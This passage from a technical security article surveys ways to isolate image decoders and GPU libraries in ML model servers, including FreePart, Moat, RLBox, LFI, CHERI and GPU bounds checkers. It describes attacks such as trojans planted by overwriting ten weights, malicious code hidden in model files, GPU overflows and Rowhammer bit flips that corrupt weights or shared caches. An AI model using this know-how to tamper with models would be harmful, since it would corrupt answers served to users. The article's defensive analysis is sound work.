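The reply is plausible for a blind overflow, because intermediate results may exist for only a few milliseconds and random changes to weights are more likely to spoil a model than to steer it. But weights stay in memory from one input to the next, and an attacker who can run code can choose which ones to change. Costales and colleagues, who had a copy of the model, planted a trojan by replacing only ten weights. The FreePart analysis assumes an attacker who can run code and knows the exact addresses to change, so the reply doesn't cover that attacker.

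A corrupted result can also do harm. A teacher would notice if a whole class scored zero, but a wrong result from the CT-scan analysis program in FreePart's case studies might look like an ordinary finding.

The process that runs the processing functions can't write to files or send data over the network, so an attacker who reads the model or a user's data there can't easily get it out. Flaws in these functions are also harder to reach with a picture alone, because by that stage the file's headers and palettes are gone and the attacker mostly controls pixel values. An attacker who can also choose a tensor's shape or supply the model has more options.

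One such attack hides malicious code in a model's weights. Ahad and colleagues reproduced it in PyTorch with code that tries to create new processes until the machine stops responding. FreePart's system-call filter blocked the attack because it doesn't allow `fork`, which no processing function needs. But the code was already running in the same process as the model, so the filter wouldn't have stopped it from altering a prediction.

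### Classmates in the same loading process

FreePart would stop the attack in the original example, because a student who takes over the loading process with a malicious image can't move the answer coordinates. But OMRChecker loads every student's sheet in that same process, so the attacker could still alter the pixels of every later sheet before OMRChecker grades it, erasing a classmate's marks or filling in different ones.

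Ahad and colleagues briefly discuss corrupted input, saying that damaging pictures the program has already processed has practically no effect and that altering the next picture "is essentially providing a crafted input". That is true if all the pictures come from the attacker, but in a class or an online service, altering the next picture lets one user submit input in another user's name. They acknowledge that other users' pictures in the loading process may be private.

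Starting a fresh loading process for each sheet would solve this, but with the start-up overhead described in the previous section. FreePart does restart a process that crashes, without restoring its variables in case an attack has corrupted them, but an attacker who wants to stay in the process will avoid crashing it.

### Annotations and misplaced functions

FreePart comes with descriptions of common data structures, such as OpenCV's image type. For a program's own data, such as `template`, the developer has to specify where it is in memory and which functions create and use it. If the developer forgets a variable, FreePart won't make it read-only, but the decoder still can't write to the host's copy because it runs in a separate process.

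Sorting a function into the wrong group can do more damage. If the function has a flaw, an attacker gains access to the data of a stage where the function doesn't belong. The program may also slow down, because data has to cross between processes more often. The dynamic tests ran 80 to 92 per cent of the functions counted in each library. For PyTorch, they ran 111 of 134 functions, a small part of what PyTorch offers. Ahad and colleagues checked the functions in their 23 programs by hand and found no mistakes, but functions that only other programs use haven't had that check.

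Functions that open model files are particularly hard to assign to a process. The paper lists PyTorch's `load()` under loading, but in the case study on malicious models it runs in the processing process because later functions depend on the model it returns. In the loading process, `load()` can pass on a corrupted model, but running it in the processing process lets a parser of untrusted files share memory with the model, which FreePart is supposed to prevent.

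FreePart also has to analyse a library again after each update. The analysis takes only an hour per program, but someone still has to check the result and test the new filters. Updates can be frequent. vLLM, for example, went from version 0.21 to 0.29 in about half a year. The filters may also break software that generates new code as it runs, as PyTorch can, because such software may need `mprotect` long after start-up.

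Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for its customers, replaced a system-call filter with gVisor partly because of this upkeep. *Rebuilding Snowpark's Execution Sandbox with gVisor* explains that customers can now run any public Python package without Snowflake maintaining a list of allowed calls for each one. But gVisor doesn't separate a decoder from a model when both run in the same sandbox.

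### Moat: watching each phase of a model's life

*Software Security, Reverse Engineering, Forensics*, the publication list of FreePart's senior author, Kwon, runs to 2025 and doesn't include a follow-up. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes Moat, a closely related design for machine-learning frameworks. Moat also relies on machine-learning programs working in predictable stages, but it looks for malicious model files instead of splitting the program into processes.

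Moat has a separate list of expected actions for each combination of framework and phase, such as loading a model in Keras or computing predictions in PyTorch. To scan a model, it works as follows:

1. It imports the framework and completes any other preparation, so that ordinary start-up activity doesn't cause an alarm.
2. It sends a signal that starts the monitoring, then loads or runs the model.
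3. It intercepts every system call and translates it into an action, such as reading a particular file or opening a network connection.
4. It compares the action with the list for that phase and records anything unexpected.
5. It sends a second signal to end the monitoring.

The five lists that Digregorio and colleagues made are short, with 4 to 21 entries each and 27 different entries in total. They compiled the lists by running 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then checking each new kind of action by hand, which took between ten minutes and three hours each time. They estimate that an experienced analyst could add a new framework in one or two days. The lists also worked unchanged on several versions of the same frameworks, which suggests that they need less upkeep than FreePart's filters.

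Moat's rules can also be more precise. They distinguish between reading the model's own file and reading the system's list of user accounts, while FreePart's filter allows or forbids opening files in general.

Moat detected all 31 sample attacks in the tests. It flagged 23 of 77,974 models from Hugging Face as they loaded, and a manual check found that all 23 were malicious. Moat therefore raised no false alarms, but the check didn't measure how many malicious models it missed. On a smaller collection that other researchers had labelled, Moat missed 21 of 80 malicious models. Digregorio and colleagues consider those 21 harmless, since 18 of them only print a message or do something similar.

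Moat would not replace FreePart, because it monitors system calls and would miss an attack that only changes numbers in memory, such as overwriting ten weights. Digregorio and colleagues note that matrix arithmetic makes no system calls either, which is why monitoring a large model's predictions takes little more time than monitoring a small one's. Moat also only records violations, though its design would allow it to stop the program. Monitoring added up to 3.2 seconds, after as much as 2.3 seconds of preparation. This delay is acceptable for scanning a file before use, but for a running service Digregorio and colleagues recommend a faster way of intercepting calls.

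### Whether the design fits today's model servers

FreePart's test programs mostly load a picture, process it, show or save the result, and repeat. A model server handles many requests at once, so it may be decoding one user's picture while running the model on another's. No single moment then separates loading from processing, so FreePart can't determine when to make data read-only.

FreePart gives each thread its own set of four workers, which avoids confusion between threads but can take a lot of memory when the model is large. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes 16 GB. With eight threads, the eight processing workers would need 128 GB for their copies of the model unless they could share one. The models in the 2023 tests were too small to raise this problem.

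Read-only protection only partly suits large models. A server that only answers questions never changes its weights, so it could in principle protect them permanently. But `mprotect` works on the computer's ordinary memory, and large models usually keep their weights in GPU memory. During training, the weights have to stay writable because every step changes them. FreePart also periodically saves the state of training functions so that it can restore them after a crash, and with a large model each save could write many gigabytes.

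The boundary between loading and processing is easier to apply to other programs. vLLM already decodes pictures in its API server and runs the model in other processes, so the decoder cannot reach the weights. Its developers could also protect other users' requests by moving the decoder into a separate process with its own filter. Only the decoded picture would need to pass back to the server, and the developers would not have to sort hundreds of functions or copy the model.

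## Isolating a library inside one process

A separate process suits a decoder that returns a finished picture in one call. Firefox, however, draws a JPEG while the file is still arriving, so it calls libjpeg for one row of pixels at a time, and hundreds of switches between processes would slow it down. *Software fault isolation* (SFI) makes frequent calls fast by keeping the library in the program's own process. The compiler makes sure that each of the library's memory accesses falls inside one assigned region. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) introduced the technique for program parts that call one another too often for separate address spaces to be practical.

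### Masking an address

Programmers write addresses in hexadecimal, which has sixteen digits, 0 to 9 and A to F. Suppose the library's region is 4 GiB (about 4.29 billion bytes) and runs from address 7 0000 0000 to 7 FFFF FFFF. Every address in the region starts with 7, and only the last eight digits vary. Before each access, the compiled code *masks* the pointer, keeping only those eight digits, and then adds the start of the region:

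| | Valid pointer | Corrupted pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Address in the pointer | 7 0000 1004 | 2 ABCD 1004 |
| Last eight digits | 0000 1004 | ABCD 1004 |
| After adding 7 0000 0000 | 7 0000 1004 | 7 ABCD 1004 |

Masking leaves the valid pointer unchanged. The corrupted one might have pointed at the model's weights, but now it points somewhere in the library's own region. Masking doesn't detect the error, so the library can still overrun its buffers, damage its own data and return a wrong picture.

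On Arm processors, a single instruction can often do all of this. For example, the compiler replaces `ldr x0, [x1]`, which reads from the address in x1, with `ldr x0, [x27, w1, uxtw]`, where w1 is the lower half of x1 and x27 holds the start of the region.

An attacker who controls the library could try to jump past the mask or make a system call directly. The compiler therefore confines jumps in the same way, and replaces system calls with calls to a *runtime*, trusted code that passes only permitted requests to the operating system. Jumps are harder to confine on x86-64, the Intel and AMD design in most servers, because its instructions vary in length. A jump into the middle of an instruction can make the processor interpret its bytes as a different instruction. SFI compilers prevent this by arranging instructions in 32-byte bundles and allowing computed jumps only to the start of a bundle.

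### From C to WebAssembly and back

WebAssembly, which browser makers designed to run compiled programs in web pages, gives the same confinement. A WebAssembly program's pointers are positions in its own block of memory, counted from zero, so it cannot address memory outside that block. It can call only outside functions that its host supplies. An access beyond the end of the block stops the program, whereas masking silently redirects an out-of-range pointer to another location in the region.

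Firefox uses WebAssembly as an intermediate step, as Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing* explains:

1. A compiler turns the library's C or C++ code into WebAssembly.
2. A tool called wasm2c translates the WebAssembly back into C, roughly one statement per instruction. This C looks nothing like the original. Where the library followed a pointer, the new code adds a position to the start of the sandbox's memory.
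3. An ordinary C compiler turns the result into machine code, which becomes part of Firefox.

Firefox therefore needs no WebAssembly engine to run the library. Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues (2019) tried this approach early on in *Gobi*, with libjpeg, libpng and zlib. All three libraries passed their own tests, and Firefox drew identical pages with them. But a program that re-encoded JPEGs at a different quality had 85 per cent overhead.

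### RLBox and tainted values

As with a separate process, the program still has to check what the library returns. Firefox uses a row number it shares with libjpeg to calculate where to write the next row of pixels. Firefox's own writes aren't masked, so a false row number could make it write to the wrong address.

Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020), in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, describe RLBox, a C++ library that gets the compiler to find such places. They had made many of these mistakes themselves, and discovered a number of them only after building RLBox. It gives every value that comes from the sandbox a *tainted* type, which the program can't use for anything risky until it has checked the value. In simplified form:

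```cpp
auto rows = sandbox.invoke(get_height, image);  // type: tainted<int>
pixels.resize(rows * 1920);                     // the compiler rejects this line

int safe_rows = rows.verify([](int r) {
    return (r >= 0 && r <= 10000) ? r : 0;      // the developer's own check
});
pixels.resize(safe_rows * 1920);                // the compiler accepts this line
```

The program can copy tainted values or do arithmetic with them, but the results are also tainted. It can't branch on a tainted value. RLBox automatically checks that a tainted pointer refers to an address in the sandbox's memory, and converts between WebAssembly's 32-bit pointers and Firefox's 64-bit ones.

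When Firefox passes data to the library, the compiler rejects any call that would give the library a pointer into Firefox's memory. The library couldn't use the pointer, and the pointer could help an attacker defeat address randomisation. The developer instead allocates shared structures inside the sandbox, where both sides can reach them. The library could then change a value after Firefox checks it but before Firefox uses it, a weakness that Cali's shared memory also has. To prevent this, RLBox either copies the value before checking it or *freezes* it, keeping a private copy and confirming that the original still matches.

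Firefox can use decoded pixels without checking or copying them, because any byte is a valid brightness. For all other data, RLBox can require a check but can't verify that the check is correct.

### Callbacks

Many libraries also call functions in the program, as libjpeg does when it needs more of the file or finds an error. These *callbacks* give a compromised library a way to run Firefox's code at the wrong moment. For instance, Firefox's error callback returns to a point that Firefox saved earlier. If libjpeg calls it before Firefox has saved anything, the attacker may gain control of where Firefox continues. When Firefox decodes two pictures at once, libjpeg could also give both threads the same decoder object, and one thread might then free a buffer that the other is still using.

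With RLBox, the developer has to register each callback and can withdraw it as soon as the library no longer needs it. The library receives the address of a *trampoline*, a short routine that switches between the library and Firefox, not the address of the Firefox function. The callback's arguments are tainted. Firefox keeps the decoder object in thread-local storage, so the library has no pointer to swap.

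### Days of work per library

A developer can add RLBox in small steps, without changing the library's source code. The developer starts with a sandbox that applies the tainted types but doesn't yet isolate the library. Each compiler error then shows the next line to change, and the program still runs and passes its tests between steps. In the last step, the developer turns on isolation.

| Library | Person-days | Lines of Firefox code before | Lines after | Different checks written |
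|---|---|---|---|---|
| libjpeg | Not measured | 720 | 1,058 | 11 |
| libpng | Not measured | 847 | 1,317 | 14 |
| zlib | 1 | 649 | 757 | 3 |
| libtheora (video) | 3 | 220 | 297 | 3 |
| libvpx (video) | 3 | 286 | 368 | 2 |
| libvorbis (audio) | 2 | 328 | 395 | 2 |

Narayan and colleagues report that converting a library took a little over two days on average, but this leaves out libjpeg and libpng, which they converted while still building RLBox. Those two needed 25 of the 35 checks, so an image decoder probably takes longer than the average. Each check is at most four lines long, but writing them was the hardest part because the developer has to know which values are valid. The paper also gives the growth in code as 25 per cent, although the figures in its table come to 37 per cent.

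Even a week per library would be little compared with the 20 or more person-months that the Rust port of dav1d took.

### Time and memory in Firefox

The main measurements compare SFI with separate processes. The SFI version used Native Client, an older system that Google has since discontinued, rather than WebAssembly.

| | SFI | Separate processes |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in page-load time | 3% | 13% |
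| Increase in peak memory | 25% | 18% |
| Time for an empty call (0.02 µs without a sandbox) | 0.22 µs | 0.47 or 7.4 µs |
| Time to create a sandbox | About 1 ms | About 2 ms |
| Memory per sandbox | 1.6 MB | 2.4 MB |
| Increase in decoding time, most JPEGs | 23–32% | Up to 41% |

The two call times for processes depend on how the library's process waits for work. It can check for new requests continuously, which is fast but keeps a processor core busy, or it can sleep until the operating system wakes it. Narayan and colleagues switched between the two methods and reserved a core for the sandboxes. When they used only the sleeping method, page-load time rose by 167 per cent.

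The page-load and memory figures come from 11 websites. The extra memory is temporary, since Firefox can discard a sandbox once it has decoded the content. The figure is high because Firefox creates a separate sandbox for each combination of library, content type and source website. At the same memory use per sandbox, a model server with one sandbox for each of eight threads would need about 13 MB, which is tiny compared with a model of several gigabytes.

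Small, heavily compressed JPEGs slowed down more, taking about 80 per cent longer with SFI and 140 per cent longer with processes. They decode in about 0.65 milliseconds, so calls take up a larger share of the total time. The added time was under 1.5 milliseconds.

A test on the Apache web server is a better guide for a busy service than the page-load figure, because a browser spends much of its time waiting for the network. When Apache used a sandboxed library to turn text files into web pages, its throughput fell by 27 per cent, from 940 requests a second to 684, and its average response time rose from 10.5 milliseconds to 14.

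### What Firefox sandboxes today

Firefox first shipped RLBox in 2020, using WebAssembly to sandbox a single library, Graphite, which arranges the letters of certain complex fonts. The sandbox increased the running time of Graphite's code by 85 per cent, but peak memory by less than 1 per cent. Few users would notice the slowdown because few pages use Graphite fonts.

Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) announced that Firefox 95 would sandbox five libraries on all its platforms: Graphite, the spelling checker Hunspell, the XML parser Expat, and the parsers for Ogg audio files and compressed WOFF2 fonts. Mozilla also began paying researchers who could escape a sandbox, even if they hadn't found a flaw in the library inside it. Firefox has since added a sixth library, SoundTouch, which changes the speed of audio.

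The six include none of the image and video decoders from the 2020 experiments, nor libwebp, whose 2023 overflow forced an emergency release of Firefox. Speed is the likely reason. Fast decoders depend on hand-written assembly, which WebAssembly can't contain, and on *vector instructions*, which process several numbers at once and have only limited support in WebAssembly.

### LFI: confinement without WebAssembly

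Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) masks addresses directly in the machine code, including hand-written assembly. *Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024) reported an overhead of 7 per cent and room for tens of thousands of 4 GiB sandboxes in one process. Later measurements come from two proposals to the developers of the LLVM compiler, Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues, in *[RFC] Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)* and its follow-up for Intel and AMD processors, Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues, in *[RFC] Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) Target for x86-64*. SPEC 2017 is a standard set of test programs.

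| Program | Processor | Slowdown, reads and writes confined | Slowdown, only writes confined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC 2017 | Apple M2 (Arm) | 6.9% | 1.6% |
| SPEC 2017 | AMD Ryzen 9 7950X | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| SPEC 2017 | Intel i7-13700K | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| libopus (audio decoding) | Pixel 9 phone (Arm) | 10.8% | 2.9% |
| dav1d (video decoding) | Pixel 9 phone (Arm) | 6.6% | 1.9% |

For comparison, Yedidia and Garfinkel (2025), in *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*, report a 37.5 per cent overhead for wasm2c on SPEC 2017 with an Arm processor. On a Pixel 7, they measured 23 nanoseconds for a call into an LFI sandbox and 6,807 nanoseconds for a switch between processes.

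A model server needs to confine a library's reads as well as its writes. Confining only writes adds less overhead, but a compromised decoder could then read access keys or other users' prompts from the server's memory and return them encoded as pixels.

LFI also compares well with rewriting a library in Rust. *Securing Native Libraries on Android with LFI*, by Yedidia, Egge and colleagues, reports that the Rust port rav1d ran 11.5 per cent slower than dav1d on a Pixel 8, about twice the gap that rav1d's developers had reported. Sandboxing the original dav1d slowed it by 6.6 per cent on a newer phone. The sandbox also protected the rest of the program from dav1d's assembly, which the Rust port leaves unchecked. However, LFI's own developers measured both slowdowns, and they used different phones. LFI also only contains an overflow that Rust would prevent.

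A bug in a large compiler could leave an access unmasked, so a separate verifier of about 400 lines checks the finished machine code and rejects anything it can't show to be safe. In *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) proved that no program the Arm verifier accepts can read outside its region.

LFI is close to production on phones but not on ordinary servers. In *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, a talk at Stanford in March 2026, Yedidia (2026) said that the compiler changes were going into LLVM 23, starting with Arm, and that Android's media software was due to use LFI. Firefox's developers are also considering it to avoid WebAssembly's limits. But LLVM's development documentation still lists the x86-64 changes that confine memory accesses and jumps as not implemented, so anyone who wants LFI on an Intel or AMD server has to use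 the LFI project's own version of the compiler.

### Memory protection keys

Some processors can confine a library without masking its pointers. With *memory protection keys*, which Intel and AMD both offer, the operating system labels each page of memory (usually 4 KB) with one of 16 keys. A processor register records which keys the current thread may use for reading and writing. Before calling libjpeg, the program would block every key except the library's and restore them afterwards. Each switch takes one instruction, WRPKRU, and some tens of processor cycles, and the library runs at full speed between switches.

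Sixteen keys are enough for a few decoders but not for a separate sandbox for every user. More seriously, any code in the process can execute WRPKRU, so an attacker who controls the library could use it to unlock all of the program's memory. Removing the instruction from the library isn't enough on x86-64, because its bytes may also occur inside longer instructions. Protection keys must therefore be combined with a way to confine the library's jumps. LFI has a mode that only confines jumps, and it slowed SPEC 2017 by 3.2 per cent on the Intel processor and 4.3 per cent on the AMD one.

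The operating system can also undermine the keys. Linux lets a process read and write its own memory through a special file, and the kernel ignores the keys during those accesses. *Endokernel* (2024) criticises earlier systems that isolate parts of a process for neglecting such kernel behaviour, which an attacker can use to bypass the monitor. A sandbox based on protection keys therefore also needs a system-call filter.

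### CHERI

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, replaces ordinary pointers with *capabilities*. A capability contains an address, the limits of the memory it may reach, and permissions such as reading or writing. The processor checks every memory access against these limits and permissions. A program can narrow a capability's limits but not widen them, and a hidden tag bit shows whether the capability is genuine. If an attacker overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and blocks any memory access through that capability.

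If torchvision gave libjpeg one capability for the uploaded file and another for the 921,600 bytes of the tensor, the first write past the tensor would stop the program. Masking would allow that write if it stayed in the library's region, so CHERI can give finer protection.

Capabilities are 16 bytes long, compared with 8 for ordinary pointers, so programs with many pointers use more memory and cache. Developers have to recompile their code and change it where it treats pointers as plain numbers. CHERI by itself doesn't stop a program from using an old capability after freeing the block, so the allocator has to find and cancel such capabilities before it reuses the memory. The main obstacle is that the Intel, AMD and standard Arm processors in model servers don't have CHERI, although Arm has built a research prototype called Morello.

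*Hardware-Assisted Fault Isolation* (Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a smaller change that would let existing processor designs confine unmodified machine code to set regions of memory. The change is also meant to resist Spectre, a family of attacks that extract data through traces left by instructions the processor runs ahead of time. Narayan and colleagues excluded those attacks from RLBox's guarantees in 2020.

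### Fitting a sandbox into a machine-learning platform

WebAssembly would slow numerical libraries the most. Its standard vector instructions handle four 32-bit numbers at a time (128 bits), while those of many server processors handle 16. A matrix multiplication that makes full use of the wider instructions could therefore run several times slower in WebAssembly. LFI keeps the processor's own vector instructions.

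Ordinary WebAssembly and LFI also limit each sandbox to 4 GiB of memory. That is enough for the largest image that vLLM accepts by default, which has about 179 million pixels and takes 537 MB in three colours, but not for the 16 GB model from the previous section. One high-definition video frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes 6.2 MB, so 4 GiB holds about 690 frames, or 29 seconds at 24 frames a second. The frames of a longer clip have to leave the sandbox in batches. Version 3.0 of the WebAssembly standard allows larger memories with 64-bit addresses, but those usually need an explicit check at each access, which takes extra time.

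Threads cause less trouble for images than for video. For images, a service can give each thread its own sandbox, but FFmpeg often splits a single video among several threads, which then have to share one. Gobi couldn't run more than one thread in a sandbox in 2019, and thread support in WebAssembly still depends on the compiler and runtime. LFI allows several threads to share a sandbox.

The host program can read the sandbox's memory directly, so a decoded tensor can stay there without being copied. However, the program must not run the library in that sandbox again until the model has finished with the tensor, because a compromised decoder could alter it. Copying the tensor out is safer.

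The best place for the sandbox boundary is below Python, around a library such as libjpeg that doesn't use Python's objects or functions. A Python extension module such as NumPy's uses them constantly, and because they are outside the sandbox, each use would need a crossing and a check. torchvision calls libjpeg from C++, the language RLBox was written for, and a developer could convert that code much as Narayan and colleagues converted Firefox's. There is less tooling for libraries called directly from Python. Yedidia and colleagues write that they haven't begun to explore automatic wrappers for Python. null program's *WebAssembly as a Python extension platform* (2026) argues that extending Python with WebAssembly modules has recently become practical, which suits small new modules better than large existing ones.

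No published project appears to have put Pillow, OpenCV, FFmpeg or NumPy in its own sandbox inside an ordinary Python process. The nearest attempts put the Python interpreter and its libraries together in one WebAssembly sandbox. HubSpot's *Supported Python Libraries* describes a complete Python 3.14 runtime compiled this way, with NumPy, Pillow and pandas built in. The sandbox protects the host from the Python program, but a flaw in Pillow could still corrupt NumPy's arrays because the two libraries share it. Users also can't install other packages that contain native code. FFmpeg and OpenCV have also been compiled to WebAssembly for browsers, but those versions don't establish how fast the libraries would run in a model server.

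### When the extra work is worthwhile

The choice between one process and two depends mostly on how often the program calls the library. The 1.7 MB picture from the section on separate processes has 650 rows and decodes in about 2.6 milliseconds. A separate process adds roughly 0.35 milliseconds if it returns the whole picture at once. LFI slows decoding by 7 per cent, which adds 0.18 milliseconds, and WebAssembly slows it by 37.5 per cent, which adds nearly 1 millisecond. If the program instead calls the library once for each row, the calls alone add 4.8 milliseconds with a separate process that sleeps between calls, and 0.015 milliseconds with LFI.

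These figures are approximate and come from different machines, but a platform that decodes whole pictures gains little speed by running the decoder in the same process as the rest of its code. On today's x86-64 servers, a separate process with a strict system-call filter is the easier choice. SFI is worth the extra work for libraries that a program calls thousands of times a second, or where each user needs a fresh sandbox.

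| Route | Strength of the boundary | Cost of one call | Slowdown inside the library | Porting effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Strong with a system-call filter, because the operating system enforces it | 0.5–7 µs | None | Adapt the calls and copy data between processes |
| WebAssembly with RLBox | Strong if the compilers and the developer's checks are correct | Close to an ordinary call | 37.5% on SPEC 2017 (Arm), 85% in Graphite | Days per library, and longer if it relies on assembly |
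| LFI | Strong if the checks are correct, with a small verifier to catch compiler errors | 0.01–0.02 µs | About 7% | Recompile the library and adapt the calls |
| Memory protection keys | Weak unless something also confines jumps and system calls | Two switches of some tens of cycles each | None, or 3–4% with confined jumps | Separate the library's memory and adapt the calls |
| CHERI | Strong, and can stop overflows within the library too | Low, with no switch between processes | Depends on the processor and the number of pointers | Recompile the software and buy new hardware |

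## Libraries that run on the GPU

cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for multiplying matrices, needs access to the model's weights because they are among the matrices it multiplies. Sandboxing the library would therefore mean putting the weights inside with it, even though they are the data the sandbox was meant to protect. An image decoder can do its job without access to the model.

cuBLAS also does most of its work on the graphics processor. It asks Nvidia's driver to start *GPU kernels*, functions that thousands of threads run at once. A system-call filter can check the request to the driver, but not the memory accesses that the GPU kernel then makes. And because cuBLAS and cuDNN are closed-source, other developers can't recompile them with the checks described in the previous section.

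### Memory on a GPU

Nvidia itself describes CUDA, the language of most GPU kernels, as not memory-safe. Each process that uses the GPU has a *context* there, with its own address space. Three kinds of memory matter most:

| Memory | Who normally uses it | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Every GPU kernel in the process | Weights, inputs and results |
| Shared | One block of threads working together | Data that the block needs often |
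| Local | A single thread | The thread's variables, and the address where a function returns |

Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, showed that an overflow in one kind of GPU memory can change data in another, and that one thread can access another's local memory. Unlike CPUs, the GPUs they tested don't separate code from data, so a faulty write can alter a GPU kernel's instructions, and the GPU can run instructions that arrived as input. Earlier studies that found such attacks impractical examined GPUs from before 2017.

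Nvidia's GPUs have address randomisation, but it had no effect in the virtual machines that Guo and colleagues tested, and one Nvidia library stays at a fixed address even when randomisation is on. Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025) also conclude in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* that GPUs urgently need better protection.

The damage may spread beyond the GPU. Recent Linux and Nvidia drivers can let GPU kernels use the host program's ordinary memory directly. *GHost in the Shell*, by Roh, Choi and colleagues, presents an attack that uses this feature to reach the host from the GPU.

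Some memory errors on the GPU also go unnoticed. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) describes a test in which 64 threads each tried to read one element of a 48-element array in shared memory. The 16 threads that read past the end received zeros, and none of the three GPU generations tested reported an error.

### Overwriting a model's weights

The Mind Control attack of 2021 exploited a memory error on the GPU to replace some of a neural network's GPU kernels with code that did nothing. The network's predictions became no better than random guesses, according to *ShadowScope* (2025), which proposes a way to detect such attacks.

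Guo and colleagues changed the weights instead. They ran four image classifiers on a server GPU in a virtual machine. They knew of no exploitable overflow in PyTorch or similar frameworks, so they planted one in a function that multiplies a matrix by a vector. A user could trigger the overflow by sending an unusually large input. In one version of the attack they chose the new weights, and in the other they could choose only which weights to overwrite. The table gives the accuracy after they changed weights in each model's first layer.

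| Model | Before | 10% of weights, chosen values | 10% of weights, unchosen values | All weights, unchosen values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 10.0% | 87.1% | 10.8% |
| VGG-19 | 83.6% | 13.5% | 74.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.0% | 58.2% | 84.9% | 65.3% |
| Vision Transformer | 93.6% | 0.1% | 92.8% | 88.5% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on the test used for the first two models and 0.1 per cent on the test used for the other two. Changing every first-layer weight to a value the attacker hadn't chosen substantially affected the accuracy of ResNet-18 and VGG-19, although Guo and colleagues write that such values left accuracy largely unaffected. The value happened to be small, like most weights, so a different one might have done more harm.

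A server keeps its model's weights in GPU memory between requests, so one malicious input could spoil the answers of every later user. But the attack only wrecked the models, whereas Costales and colleagues' trojans made models give answers the attacker chose. An operator who regularly tested the server on a few known pictures would probably notice the damage.

### Errors in real GPU kernels

Researchers have since found memory errors in the frameworks that no one had planted. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests single operations, as IvySyn does, but uses a constraint solver to find unusual but valid combinations of sizes and settings. On an Nvidia H100, it found 13 previously unknown bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu. Seven were invalid memory accesses. Five of those, all in PyTorch, produced no error message and showed up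 only under Nvidia's debugging tool, Compute Sanitizer.

These bugs may be hard for outsiders to trigger. One example sets the width of a PyTorch output to about 67 million values, which a user who uploads a photograph normally can't do. The risk is greater where outsiders can set an operation's parameters or supply the model.

A memory error has also changed a language model's output by accident. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (2026) attributes only seven of roughly 300 issues to improper memory access. One was in FlashInfer, a library that vLLM can use. A GPU kernel that picks the model's next *token*, a word or part of a word, used the same variable for input and output where Nvidia's code required two. The kernel sometimes returned a number that matched no token, even when only one token was possible. Giving the output its own variable fixed the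 problem.

### Bit flips, and a driver that trusts the GPU

In *GPUHammer*, the Rowhammer hardware attack described earlier produced eight bit flips on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card. A single flip in a weight lowered the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used bit flips on a GPU to gain access to all of its memory, including other processes' data. They then changed one instruction in the GPU's copy of cuBLAS, which reduced the accuracy of five classifiers from 57–80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent and changed running times by less than 7 per cent. The weights were intact, so checking them would not have revealed the attack.

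Besides weights and code, attackers can target cached results. When many requests begin with the same instructions, vLLM can process those instructions once and keep the result in GPU memory. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) points out that nothing checks this shared copy for changes, so one flipped bit affects every request that uses it. By default, those requests can come from different customers.

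All these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the victim's GPU. GPUHammer and GPUBreach also require error-correcting memory to be off, which Lin and colleagues found was the default at two cloud providers. Turning it on makes the attacks harder, though perhaps not impossible, but slows the card by up to 10 per cent and uses about 6 per cent of its memory. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, notes that GPUHammer tested only one GPU, and presents further attacks from modern GPUs.

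GPUBreach also exploited ordinary memory errors. Nvidia's driver runs with the operating system's privileges, and in dozens of places it used lengths or positions supplied by the GPU without checking them. By falsifying this data, Lin and colleagues gained full control of the host computer. The hardware that restricts which host memory a GPU can reach was switched on, but it didn't stop the attack because the driver itself made the faulty writes. A program that uses the length reported by a sandboxed decoder without checking it is vulnerable in the same way.

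### Bounds checks on the GPU

A bounds checker records where each block of GPU memory starts and how large it is, then checks memory accesses against that record. Compute Sanitizer, like other sanitisers, is too slow for a production service.

In *cuCatch*, the compiler adds memory-safety checks. These slow programs by 19 per cent on average. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025) reports that *cuCatch* also uses 12.5 per cent more memory, which is another 2 GB for a model with 16 GB of weights. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores the bounds next to each buffer and marks the pointers to it. It runs on existing Nvidia GPUs, with an average slowdown of 13 per cent and only 0.3 per cent more memory, or about 48 MB for the same model. Its evaluation covered 44 programs, including two Llama language models.

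At 13 per cent overhead, a company would need about 113 GPUs to do the work of 100, which many will consider too expensive to use permanently. Running the checks on a small share of requests would cost less and could still find accidental errors, but it wouldn't reliably stop an attacker.

Hardware checks could have much lower overhead. *Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proposes GPUShield, which caused little slowdown in 105 benchmarks. But GPUShield can protect only 128 blocks of memory at a time, and it doesn't detect use after free. GPUArmor, a research design from Nvidia, removes the limit on the number of blocks and slows programs by 2.3 per cent. A version with similar overhead works without recompiling the software, so it would suit closed-source libraries.

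GPUArmor's overhead is low partly because a GPU can run other threads while some wait for a check. However, the figures come from simulations of 28 GPU kernels used in science, graphics and mobile networks, none of them a neural network. No GPU on sale uses either design.

### Several customers on one GPU

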